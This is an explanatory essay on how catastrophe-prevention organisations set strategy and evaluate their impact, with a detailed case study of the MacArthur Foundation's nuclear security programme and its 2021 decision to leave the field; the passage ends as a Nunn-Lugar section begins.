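# Strategy and evaluation in organisations that try to prevent technological catastrophe

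## Why success is hard to see when the goal is that nothing happens

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes death or damage on a global scale. Since the 1950s a small number of organisations have tried to lower that chance. They include charities that do research or bring together scientists from rival states, foundations that fund such work, and a few government programmes. They all succeed if the war or pandemic does not happen, but in most years it would not happen even if nobody did anything useful to prevent it.

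Other organisations find out sooner when they are failing. A bakery that sells bad bread loses customers within weeks, and the baker either improves the bread or closes. Losing customers is market feedback, which is one kind of feedback loop. In a feedback loop, people try something, see the result soon enough to learn from it, adjust and try again. Vaccine researchers have no such customers, but they do have a feedback loop, because they can compare infection rates in people who received the vaccine and people who did not. An organisation that tries to prevent nuclear war has neither market feedback nor a feedback loop. Funders such as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, have long considered how heavily that should count against its cause.

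### Who pays and who benefits

Market feedback depends on the same person paying for a product and using it, as when a customer buys bread and eats it. In *Strategic Performance Measurement and Management in Nonprofit Organizations*, Robert Kaplan (2001) observed that a nonprofit separates these roles. Donors pay and other people receive the service, so donors have no direct experience of what their money bought.

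In a 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used this gap to explain why nonprofits exist. Contract failure, in Hansmann's sense, occurs when the person who pays cannot tell whether the seller delivered what the contract promised. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief in a foreign country, where a donor who cannot watch the food arrive has little reason to trust a company whose owners may keep whatever they do not spend. The law forbids a nonprofit to pay its surplus to owners (the nondistribution constraint), so its managers have less to gain by cheating.

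Scholars disagree about how widely the theory applies. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* would apply it only to donors, not to customers. Hansmann had already argued in 1981, in reply to a different critic, that the problem is much weaker in nonprofits funded by fees, such as nursing homes and summer camps, than in those funded by gifts. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms.

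Organisations that try to prevent catastrophes are funded by gifts, grants or taxes, the case where the theory is strongest. Even there, the theory covers only dishonesty. The ban on distributing profits does not stop a charity whose staff never misspend a cent from pursuing a useless method for thirty years. The beneficiaries cannot raise the alarm either, because the people whom a war would have killed do not know who they are, whereas a village that receives no grain can complain.

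Many donors do not make up for this by demanding evidence. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Why Measure*, which draws on nearly 60 interviews with philanthropists, funders and nonprofit executives, reports a complaint from Jumpstart, an American early-education charity. Jumpstart kept growing and its measurements of its results kept improving, and "still no one ever comes back to us" offering more money as a result.

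### What stands in for the result

Evaluators divide the results of such work into stages. Outputs are what an organisation produces, such as a report or a training course. Outcomes are what others do differently as a result, such as a laboratory tightening its safety rules after its director reads the report. Impact is the final change in the world, which here means lower risk. Many manuals reserve "impact" for long-term change in a whole society, while Alnoor Ebrahim, in *Measuring Social Change*, uses it for the difference an intervention makes at any level, however soon it appears.

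An organisation's impact is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without its work. If a charity urges a laboratory to tighten its rules, and the laboratory was about to do so anyway, the charity can point to an outcome but has had no impact.

Nobody can observe a reduction in risk, so organisations measure proxies instead. Kaplan describes how this went at the Nature Conservancy, an American charity that protects the habitats of rare species. The charity could at least count the species it was trying to save, but for years it judged its progress by "bucks and acres", the money it raised and the land it acquired. In the 1990s its revenue grew by 18% a year and the area it protected more than doubled. Its managers then reluctantly concluded that this growth might be doing little to help species survive.

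Proxies for catastrophic risk also tend to come in layers, some easier to measure than others. A team that searches genetic sequencing data for dangerous viruses can learn within months how reliably it detects a virus it already knows, and improve its methods accordingly. But these results won't show whether the next great pandemic will come from a virus of that sort, or how many deaths an earlier warning would avert.

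Rosabeth Moss Kanter and David Summers (1989), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, recommended that nonprofits use several measures, some for long-term outcomes and some for current activity, because donors, staff and clients judge the same organisation by different standards and often clash over them. Businesses need several measures too, since, as Ebrahim points out, a firm's share price can rise while it loses money. But firms broadly agree that profit matters, and nonprofits have no such shared measure.

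Ebrahim argues that what an organisation measures should depend on how well cause and effect are understood in its field and how much control it has over outcomes. Where both are low, as they are for a group working against nuclear war, Ebrahim recommends tracking outputs and not claiming credit for changes in society. This would spare the group's donors some inflated claims, but it wouldn't tell them whether the group is making nuclear war less likely, which is presumably what they care about most. Ebrahim concedes that the argument will trouble some readers for that reason.

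### Fifty quiet years

Even decades without a catastrophe may not show whether a prevention programme worked. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is 1% every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of fifty years without nuclear war is then 0.99^50, or about 60%. If a programme halves the yearly risk to 0.5%, that chance rises to about 78%, so fifty peaceful years are more likely than not with or without the programme.

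The ratio between those two chances, 0.78 to 0.60 or about 1.3, measures how strongly fifty years of peace support the view that the programme worked. An observer who began by thinking it equally likely that the programme halved the risk and that it did nothing should, after those fifty years, put the probability that it worked at 56%. Reaching 95% would take about 585 years without a war. Even if the alternative to "did nothing" is a programme that removes the risk entirely, fifty years of peace raise the probability that it worked only from 50% to 62%. A war would not settle whether the programme halved the risk or did nothing, because one is fairly likely within fifty years in either case (about 22% if it halved the risk, 40% if it did nothing). A war in that period should lower the observer's confidence in the programme from 50% to 36%.

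The same reduction in risk would be easy to detect in a vaccine trial. If 1% of unvaccinated people die of a disease each year and a vaccine halves that, a one-year trial with 10,000 people in each group will see about 100 deaths in one group and 50 in the other, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. The trial collects 20,000 person-years of evidence in that year, whereas observing the whole world for a year provides only one world-year.

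Real cases are harder than the example because nobody knows whether the yearly risk was 1% to begin with. Even at almost 6% a year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of fifty years without a war, so the record alone rules out very little. The risk also changes with governments and weapons, and several organisations usually work on the same danger at once. Some groups use models instead. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), for example, calculates how many lives its research can be expected to save. Others look at accidents and false alarms, which are more frequent than wars, but estimating the probability of war from them requires an account of how a false alarm could lead to war.

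### Theories of change

When an organisation writes such an account of its own work, the result is called a theory of change. It sets out the steps by which the organisation expects its activities to lead to its goal. Carol Weiss, an American evaluation scholar who had argued since 1972 that evaluation needs theory, did much to popularise the term. Her 1995 paper *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* examined new American anti-poverty schemes that worked on schools, health, housing and jobs in one neighbourhood at the same time. Evaluators usually judged such schemes by statistics like crime or graduation rates. Weiss objected that these figures hardly move because they cover everyone in the area, that they change for many reasons unconnected with the scheme, and that nobody knows how long the scheme's effects should take to appear. All three objections apply even more strongly to the fifty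 quiet years.

Weiss proposed that evaluators identify the assumptions behind a programme and check them one at a time. As an example, Weiss broke a job-training course for disadvantaged young people into fifteen small steps. Young people must hear of the course, sign up and keep attending; the trainers must teach well; employers must have decent jobs to offer and hire the graduates, who must then stay. Any of these steps can fail, which helps to explain why even the best such courses raised employment by only 5 to 10 percent. If fifteen independent steps each succeed nine times in ten, all of them succeed about one time in five.

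A research group that hopes to prevent nuclear war might expect its work to reduce the risk through a series of steps. It publishes a study of launch procedures, officials read it and find it persuasive, they change the procedures, and the change makes a mistaken launch less likely in a crisis. Evaluators can check each step up to the change in procedures, but the claim that the change makes a mistaken launch less likely rests on argument.

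Weiss recognised three weaknesses in the method. Colleagues who write down their assumptions may find that they disagree about what they are doing. Publishing a theory is also politically risky, because it gives opponents something to attack. Most seriously, a theory may be worded so loosely, as in "raise awareness among decision-makers", that no finding could count against it. Weiss therefore advised stating what the theory excludes as well as what it includes.

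Theory-based evaluation spread quickly, but practice lagged behind the method. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published evaluations and found that they did not always make clear how the data bore on the theory, although in at least one case the approach exposed unnecessary parts of a programme. *Theory-Based Evaluation* (Rogers, 2007) reported that theories of change had become commonplace and that evaluators often used them simplistically.

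### Testing the chain without a trial

A controlled trial is the best test of most programmes, but nobody can run one on a global treaty because there is only one world. Even for ordinary campaigns to change a policy, Welle and Punton (2015), in *Process Tracing in Impact Evaluation*, doubted that randomised trials give the most satisfactory answers. Evaluators in this position often settle for showing that the work contributed to a result, which is a weaker claim than that it was the only cause.

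John Mayne, a former official of Canada's Office of the Auditor General, described a procedure for judging whether a programme contributed to a result in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief for managers in agricultural research. An evaluator may infer that the programme contributed if its theory of change is plausible and accepted by at least some key players, it carried out its activities, the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator has either ruled out other influences or given them their share of the credit. The process is iterative. The evaluator sets out the causal question and the theory, gathers existing evidence, assembles a "contribution story", looks for its weak links, collects new evidence on those and revises the story. Mayne also wanted an early check on whether an important contribution was likely at all, given the size of the programme and of the problem.

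The main difficulty in evaluating work on catastrophic risk is how far along the chain of results the evaluator has to go. Mayne distinguished results that a programme controls from those it influences directly and those it influences only indirectly, through people it never meets. A vaccination programme only has to show that it delivered the vaccinations, because earlier research has established that they immunise. Similarly, an evaluator may stop at a change in behaviour if previous studies have shown that the change brings the benefit. Organisations that work to prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics also want to stop there, but they have no such studies to rely on, so when they say that a new rule lowers the risk, they are assuming the point that critics dispute.

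*Tools and Tips* (2021), by Itad, a consultancy that evaluates development and advocacy work, says that contribution analysis does not suit questions about return on investment. A foundation would therefore need another method to judge whether its next million would do more good in nuclear policy or in pandemic preparedness.

Process tracing tests a causal claim by following documents, dates and testimony step by step through one historical case, which provides the detailed evidence a contribution story needs. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how finding or not finding a piece of evidence affects the claim. The table applies them to an invented claim that a charity's briefing led a ministry to change its policy.

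| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it does not | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly more likely | The claim is slightly less likely | Officials attended the charity's seminar that year |
| Hoop | The claim survives, unproved | The claim falls | The briefing reached the ministry before the policy changed |
| Smoking gun | The claim stands | The claim is somewhat weaker | An internal memo gives the briefing as the reason |
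| Doubly decisive | The claim stands and its rivals fall | The claim falls | The memo, together with records that exclude every other explanation |

A single piece of evidence rarely passes the doubly decisive test, so investigators usually have to combine several. Collier illustrates this kind of reasoning with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a guard dog's silence in the night is a clue because the dog would probably have barked at a stranger. A year without nuclear war is weak evidence that prevention worked, because war was unlikely that year anyway.

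Methodologists now often use probability in process tracing, weighing evidence by how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if it is false. A memo twenty times more likely to exist if the briefing changed the policy than if it did not would move an observer as far as almost six hundred quiet years would, but only on the question of who changed the policy. The memo has no bearing on whether the new policy made anyone safer.

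Process tracing can still tell us something about wars that did not happen if somebody decided against them. One of Collier's examples is the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's 1999 study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises after 1945. Tannenwald credits a "nuclear taboo" that grew out of public horror at their use in the Second World War. To support this explanation, a researcher must show from papers and memoirs that the horror was real and widespread and that it became a norm among policymakers, and must then weigh it against other explanations, such as fear of retaliation. Decisions leave records of this kind, but there are hardly any for a war that nobody came near to starting.

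Evaluators need to treat their own sources with the same suspicion. Bennett's *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* advises researchers to look widely for rival explanations, to test the programme's own theory as hard as the others, and to consider their witnesses' biases. Bias is a practical problem in this field because the people who know most about an organisation's influence are often its staff, its grantees or the officials it lobbied. Worked examples of process tracing are also scarce. Punton and Welle's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* drew on two early ones, including a study of Oxfam Great Britain's contribution to the cause of universal health care in Ghana, and *Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* (2023) still found few accounts of the method in use.

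### Three questions and nine cases

Anyone judging an organisation of this kind has to ask how it chose its strategy, what it accepted as evidence that it had prevented harm, and what it did when informed people disagreed with its core assumption. A core assumption is a belief about the danger or its remedy without which the strategy makes no sense, such as that a certain technology is possible or that talks between scientists can restrain governments. The first question matters because an organisation can take on work that its strategy does not include. Kaplan once spent two days helping an international relief agency turn its strategy into measurable objectives. At the end, a manager remarked that the list omitted the land mine programme, which no strategy document had mentioned. There was money and public interest in land mines, and the agency had drifted into working on them.

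Nine cases have left enough on paper to answer the three questions at least in part:

- the MacArthur Foundation's grants on nuclear danger;
- the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons;
- the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War;
- METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities;
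- ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster;
- the Foresight Institute, which set out to prepare the world for nanotechnology;
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger from AI more capable than people;
- GiveWell and the funder that grew out of it, Coefficient Giving;
- the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict such dangers and why they disagree.

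Of these examples, only Nunn-Lugar was a government programme. States do far more than charities to prevent catastrophes, but they classify much of the work and mix it with other aims, such as winning wars. Companies seldom sell this kind of work, for the reason Hansmann gave, that buyers could not check what they were paying for. Nonprofits have to persuade donors in writing, so they publish their strategies and sometimes their evaluations.

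That also makes them an unrepresentative sample. It leaves out organisations that closed quietly without leaving documents and those that never let an outsider look. No nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI catastrophe has occurred on a global scale, so there are no ultimate failures to compare with the successes, and nobody can calculate from nine such cases how often this work succeeds. Bennett makes a more modest claim for single cases, that a researcher who understands how a cause produced its effect in one place has strong clues about the conditions under which it will do so in another.

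## The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme: a theory of change tested and ended

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest foundations in the United States, spent $460 million on nuclear security in the three decades before 2015, according to *Nuclear Challenges*, its own account of the work. In 2015 it made the field a "Big Bet", its term for a time-limited programme meant to bring about transformative change. The programme, also called Nuclear Challenges, had a theory of change with dates for the later steps. The foundation paid outside evaluators to check progress towards those steps, learned in 2020 that it was unlikely to reach them, and decided within months to stop funding nuclear work.

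### The steps and their deadlines

A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which specialists call weapons-usable material. Governments had cut the world's nuclear weapons from about 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to nearly 16,000 by 2015, but had not cut their stocks of material to match. The remaining material could have fuelled tens of thousands more weapons. The foundation wanted every country to stop producing the material and get rid of what it had.

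*Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation by the consultancy ORS Impact, sets out how the foundation hoped to reach its goal. The grants paid research groups to develop policies and take them to officials, supported talks between rival countries, and trained and strengthened the organisations themselves. In the short term, officials would have better proposals, understand the subject better and stay in touch with their counterparts abroad. By 2025 this would help to stabilise the nuclear regime, meaning the treaties, agreements and habits of restraint through which states manage nuclear weapons. A stable regime would then allow governments to negotiate an agreement by 2030 to end production and eliminate the stocks. Meanwhile grantees would press particular countries to reduce their own stocks, which the foundation thought would make a global agreement more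 likely.

This theory has far fewer steps than the fifteen Weiss found in a job-training course, and most of the difficulty is in the step from well-informed officials to a stable regime. The first deadline also depended on the 2020 American presidential election, because the planners assumed that if a president sympathetic to the regime won, stabilising it would take that president's entire term.

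Between October 2014 and June 2020 the foundation made 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million, or about $17.5 million a year. From 2016 it was the largest funder in the field.

Donald Trump's election in November 2016 upset the plan less than a year after the board had approved it. Nuclear experts feared that the new administration would damage the regime, and in September 2017 the board agreed to spend more on protecting it. The foundation also stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan. Its methods, priority countries and expected results changed little. The programme was still meant to produce a stable regime by 2025 and a global agreement by 2030, although its staff now expected mainly to limit damage.

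### How the evaluators worked

ORS Impact collected its evidence between May 2019 and June 2020. Its staff interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and other funders, and read grant reports. One subcontractor analysed what members of Congress said in public about nuclear weapons. Another built a scorecard of lawmakers' actions on nuclear legislation across six Congresses, going back to 2009.

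Gienapp and colleagues described their findings using a scale from the evaluation writer Liz Ruedy. A palliative gain slows a decline, a stabilising gain stops it, and a transformative gain reverses it. If a treaty is collapsing, for instance, talks that delay its end are palliative, a deal that keeps it in force is stabilising, and a new treaty with lower limits is transformative.

The scale lets an evaluator credit work even when the world ends up worse than before, if it would have been worse still without the work. But it does not measure the size of an effect. Delaying the end of a major treaty by five years may prevent more harm than a transformative change to a minor policy.

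Much of the evidence came from people with a stake in the findings. The evaluators checked some of the grantees' claims with government officials, but many of those officials had worked with the grantees. The evaluators admitted that they could hardly isolate the effect of particular grants. They looked for themes that recurred across their sources, but did not test each claim of influence against rival explanations, as process tracing requires.

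The theory was also harder to test because many grantees had not known what it was. Several told the evaluators that they had understood little of the strategy when they received their grants, and the foundation did not hold meetings to explain the theory until September and October 2019.

### What the grants achieved

The short-term steps largely worked. Grantees produced many policy proposals, which reached senior congressional staff and several government departments, and officials said in interviews that they had found the advice useful.

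Since 2017 the foundation had paid for 18 fellows to work on nuclear issues for members of both parties, nine in the House and nine in the Senate. In the Congress that began in 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills. But a senator who already cares about nuclear weapons is more likely to want a fellow, and the evaluators could not tell whether some of the hosts would have acted the same way without one. Nuclear issues made up less than 1% of members' public statements between 2016 and 2019. The number of members who discussed them regularly rose from 17 to 27, but most of that group took positions that did not support the regime.

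Grantees also kept up unofficial talks with Russians, Iranians and North Koreans when official contact was poor. The American government sometimes gave participants questions or messages to pass on. The evaluators classed most of this work as palliative. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. After the United States left the agreement, grantees worked to keep European governments committed to it. One grantee said that "a slow death" of the agreement was better than a quick one.

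The clearest gains were in individual countries, and the evaluators singled out four.

The first was a plant in South Carolina intended to turn surplus American weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees argued for years that it was dangerous and unnecessary, and proposed other ways to dispose of the plutonium. By 2014 the expected cost of finishing it had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion. In 2017 Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction, and in 2018 the government ended the project. Officials confirmed that grantees had shaped the debate, but the rise in cost might have ended the project without them. Congress has since funded the production of plutonium cores for bombs at the same site.

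The second was American naval fuel. US submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and grantees urged Congress to pay for research into a less dangerous fuel. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019, despite resistance from naval officials. Congressional staff confirmed the grantees' influence. The funding was an early step, and no American submarine had changed fuel.

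In Japan, the third case, a grantee saw that a nuclear agreement with the United States would be open for renegotiation in 2018 and began pressing both governments in 2015. In July 2018 Japan publicly accepted for the first time that it needed to reduce its plutonium stockpile. Its Atomic Energy Commission issued a more detailed policy that included some of the grantee's specific recommendations. This overlap is better evidence of the grantee's influence than a friendly interview, because a general shift in the Japanese government's thinking would be less likely to produce those particular recommendations.

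The fourth case, in Finland, was still a pilot. A grantee was working with the nuclear regulator on a tamper-proof digital record of waste buried deep underground.

In all these cases, governments were already making decisions about the material. Gienapp and colleagues found that grantees could use such opportunities well but could rarely create them.

### No line of sight

The evaluators then asked whether there was a "line of sight" to the later goals, meaning evidence that progress so far made the later steps likely. Two of the four signs of a stable regime listed in the theory of change had held up. No new country had acquired nuclear weapons, and the number of weapons had not risen significantly. But the grants did not directly address either, so the evaluators could not credit the programme with them.

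The other two signs were that treaties had suffered no serious damage and that policymakers believed the regime was stable. Neither was present. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 and, in 2019, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned a class of American and Russian missiles. In 2020 it decided to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allows member states to make unarmed surveillance flights over one another. Gienapp and colleagues judged the regime "considerably weaker" than when the programme began and saw no clear path to a stable one by 2025.

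Prospects for the 2030 agreement were no better. Before the programme started, some grantees had helped draft a treaty that would ban further production of weapons-usable material, and in 2018 they advised a UN group preparing for such a treaty. Progress then stalled before formal negotiations began. A global agreement was the programme's long-term goal, but it had not been a main focus of the grants.

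The stockpiles changed little. Estimated world stocks of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, while plutonium stocks rose from 505 tonnes to 520. The 2019 uranium figure had a margin of error of 130 tonnes, mostly because of Russian secrecy, which was more than twice the apparent fall. The evaluators found no link between the grants and these changes.

### Why the evaluators could not explain the failure

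Gienapp and colleagues suggested several reasons for the lack of progress beyond the first steps, but did not choose between them. The political climate may have been too hostile. The data may have been too thin to reveal connections between the grants and the state of the regime. Or the theory may have been wrong that good advice and dialogue would be enough.

Every explanation predicts what the evaluators saw: well-informed officials, useful proposals and a regime that deteriorated anyway. Telling the explanations apart would have required a similar programme in a more favourable political period, or at least a theory of change that specified the political conditions it needed. If the foundation had written in 2015 that the later steps required an American president who valued treaties, everyone could have seen by early 2017 that a necessary condition was missing. Failure after that would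 have been weak evidence about whether the other steps were sound. Weiss's advice to state what a theory excludes would have helped, and the evaluators asked the foundation to clarify how far the strategy depended on outside events.

The evaluators did find faults unrelated to Trump. The grants covered so many topics that the evaluators sometimes couldn't see how they added up to a common result. Grantees competed for a small pool of money, which discouraged them from co-ordinating. They mostly met mid-level officials, but presidents and ministers make the largest nuclear decisions. The foundation had decided against campaigns to win over the public because it expected them to be expensive and uncertain. It also seemed to assume that the United States could persuade Iran and North Korea to show restraint without first cutting its own arsenal.

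These faults would have remained under a friendlier president, but they would have mattered less. Organisations that can use political openings but not create them will look effective in some periods and ineffective in others, even if the quality of their work never changes.

### Hewlett's programme in better years

The Hewlett Foundation, based in California, ran a Nuclear Security Initiative from 2008 to 2014, when there was more political opportunity for such work. In 2007 four former American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and Barack Obama then won the presidency on a platform that included nuclear security. Hewlett made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, a quarter of what MacArthur later spent, and gave more than half of the money to five organisations.

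ORS Impact's 2015 evaluation, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, credits Hewlett's programme with contributing to New START, a treaty signed in 2010 that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty needed the approval of the US Senate, which interviewees said was far from assured. Hewlett's grants allowed the Ploughshares Fund, a charity that raises and distributes money for nuclear disarmament, to co-ordinate a campaign that combined research, advocacy and communications. ORS Impact did not claim that the treaty would have failed without Hewlett.

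The comparison suggests that climate matters, but it doesn't settle why MacArthur's later steps failed, because Hewlett also did more to build public campaigns, which the evaluators found missing at MacArthur. Either difference might explain why only Hewlett could point to a treaty.

Hewlett's own measures were of little help. It set more than 100 policy targets, and its staff judged that over 80% of grants met their targets. ORS Impact questioned how candid the grantees' reports had been, since a grantee that admitted failure might lose its funding. It also criticised the foundation for keeping the ratification of a nuclear test ban as a target after the political opportunity had passed. In its view, most progress in policy change is hidden, and Hewlett had concentrated too much on final policy victories and too little on earlier gains, such as better relationships and stronger organisations.

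A weakness of the iceberg as a method of evaluation is that evaluators who keep asking grantees about hidden gains will usually hear of some, whether or not they are real. Interviewees first told ORS Impact that work on US-China relations and on agreements within NATO had stalled, but they described significant progress when the evaluators questioned them further. Some of that progress may have been real.

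In a March 2015 report on Hewlett, ORS Impact warned against ambitious targets that did not fit a programme's length and methods. That December, MacArthur's board endorsed a strategy to eliminate the world's stocks of weapons-usable material.

### The decision to leave

The 2020 evaluators recommended that MacArthur repair its strategy: define a stable regime, decide which results were essential, help grantees work together and consider building public support. They did not recommend ending the programme, though their task did not include comparing it with other uses of the money.

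The foundation reviewed its strategy in late 2020. In early 2021 Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, in *impactful grantees and political conditions*, reported the nuclear staff's two main conclusions, that the grantees had deeply affected the field and that the goals could be reached only under the right political conditions. They welcomed Joe Biden's election but thought it would probably not be enough to bring substantial progress in the time available. Their statement emphasised the political climate and did not mention the evaluators' doubts about the theory of change. In February 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after 2023.

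In their statement, the staff also said that the Trump administration's actions had made it impossible to reduce nuclear risk in recent years. That is true compared with 2015, but work that kept diplomats talking or helped to delay the collapse of an agreement may have left the risk lower than it would have been without the grants, even as the total rose.

The foundation committed about $30 million to a final set of grants, 52 by its own count. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater write that the staff now placed less weight on particular policy outcomes and more on developing the field. ORS Impact interviewed 68 people to evaluate the main groups of grants, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) gives these ratings. On its four-point scale, "mixed" ranks above "some" and below "good".

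| Purpose of the grants | Money | Organisations | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Question deterrence theory, the idea that fear of retaliation prevents nuclear attack | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Limit the security risks of building more nuclear power stations to slow climate change | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Support established organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

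These goals were closer to what grantees could control, in keeping with Ebrahim's advice for fields where cause and effect are poorly understood. That also made them easier to assess, but good ratings on them do not show that nuclear war became less likely. The foundation's exit also put progress on them at risk. Some grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave it, because of poor working conditions and a shortage of money. The established organisations earned the best rating for their efforts to find new funders, but only about half had found any replacement money, and most worried about sustaining their work.

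MacArthur gave its grantees more warning than Hewlett had given, and Hewlett's fellow funders had called its departure abrupt and opaque. Even so, MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should plan the end of a programme from the start and be clear about it. The 2024 evaluators noted that the programme had ended earlier than planned and at a "sensitive moment".

### The critics and the foundation's reply

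Many of those who objected had relied on the foundation's money. Matthew Bunn directs a Harvard programme on nuclear security that received more than half of its funding from MacArthur. He told Bender (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, that the foundation supplied 40 to 55 percent of the world's non-government funding for nuclear policy. Robert Gallucci, a former president of the foundation and an American nuclear negotiator, called the decision "unwise and profoundly regrettable".

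The most telling objection came from the Arms Control Association, a Washington think tank that received $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur. In its *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the association's leaders asked why the foundation had not chosen another goal when it could not meet the first. They pointed out that MacArthur's grantees had made progress in other areas of nuclear policy, where the foundation could have put its resources.

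Michael Krepon, a veteran arms-control analyst and another beneficiary of the foundation, thought the test itself was misconceived. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he argued that the foundation had picked a problem nobody could solve in a few years, saw that it persisted, and left. He thought that important problems of this kind need constant management, and that every year without a nuclear war is a success for those who fund the work.

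Krepon is right about the choice of goal, but years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that any funder's work was effective. John Tierney, who directs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, cited firmer evidence, the fall from over 70,000 warheads to under 15,000 since the Reagan administration. But governments made those cuts, and the total does not show how much charities contributed.

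The foundation replied that Big Bets were time-limited by design and that its review had found the goals out of reach within the programme's timeframe, a position it repeated in *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. It also warned that treating the 2020 evaluation as a judgement on the nuclear field or on its grantees in general would be a misuse of the report. The warning was fair, but it weakens the foundation's defence, because an evaluation that does not judge the field cannot by itself justify leaving it.

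Other reasons probably contributed to the decision to end the programme. The foundation described the evaluation as one of several inputs to its review. Krepon blamed new leadership and changing fashions among funders, and noted that the foundation was now turning to homelessness. Emma Belcher, who had overseen the nuclear programme, had left to run the Ploughshares Fund. Foundations are entitled to change their priorities, but doing so is different from finding that the grants had failed.

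### Treaties and money since 2021

Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START, a treaty the evaluators had feared for, by five years at the beginning of 2021, just before the foundation announced its exit. The foundation's 2017 change of emphasis had rested on the hope that the main treaties would survive until a friendlier American government arrived, and New START did. Grantees had worked for the extension, but their contribution may have been small, because Biden wanted it and Russia had offered it without conditions.

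But Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in about half a century. The Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control* reports the dispute over whether to keep the limits for longer. Opponents argued that the limits would stop the United States from responding to China's growing arsenal. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation that negotiated New START, testified that it would be better to keep Russia limited for at least another year while preparing for the Chinese threat. The foundation was right to doubt that a stable regime could be reached by 2025.

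The effect on nuclear philanthropy is less certain, partly because the main index relies on what funders report and omits anonymous donors. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) used this index to estimate private funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur supplied about $15 million, or a third. That share is well below Bunn's estimate. Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give about $10 million a year, so Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023.

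Even so, Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible" loss of expertise, because MacArthur's large, flexible, multi-year grants had supported organisations with few other major donors. The 2024 evaluation likewise reported that the field had fewer resources and that MacArthur had been the largest foundation left in it. The Ford, Skoll, W. Alton Jones and Hewlett foundations had withdrawn or cut back before MacArthur decided to leave.

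Toma also saw an opportunity in the exit. Funders sometimes keep weak organisations alive out of habit or loyalty, and some of those organisations might now merge or close while new groups tried different approaches. But that benefit depends on new funding, and established organisations were still struggling to replace MacArthur's grants in 2024.

### Was ending the programme a sound response?

The evidence gave the foundation good reason to abandon the 2025 and 2030 goals. It gave much less reason to leave nuclear work, because the programme's main achievement was to slow a decline and nobody had estimated the value of doing so.

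Slowing a decline can prevent as much harm as making an improvement. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war would otherwise rise from 1% to 1.5%, and grants hold it at 1.4%. Over the next ten years, they lower the chance of a war by about 0.9 percentage points. Grants that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% in a calmer decade would lower the chance of a war by about the same amount. Yet anyone comparing the risk with its earlier level would judge the first programme a failure and the second a success.

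The example shows that palliative work can be valuable, but MacArthur's may not have been. The evaluators could show that dialogues continued and that officials valued them, but not that the dialogues averted a crisis or kept a treaty alive. Delaying the end of an agreement is most valuable if the world is safer during the extra time, or if a government willing to rescue the agreement takes office before it ends. New START lasted until Biden could extend it, while the efforts to save the Iran agreement achieved much less.

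To decide whether to stay, the foundation needed to compare the likely value of this work with what the same money could do elsewhere, such as on climate change or homelessness. The evaluation had not attempted that comparison. A sounder response to its findings would have been to stop pursuing the global agreement, keep the country-level work with the best evidence, and fund a smaller group of experts to be ready for the next political opening. Spending less would also have been reasonable, since the evaluators had found that even capable grantees could do little without such an opening.

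The case for keeping some experts in place is that openings can come with little notice, and training people who can use them takes years. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, some of MacArthur's earlier grantees helped shape the Nunn-Lugar programme to secure Soviet weapons.

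## Nunn-Lugar and Pugwash: tracing credit for nuclear dangers reduced

The Nunn-Lugar Act allowed the Pentagon to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The break-up left thousands of Soviet warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which then nominally had the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals.

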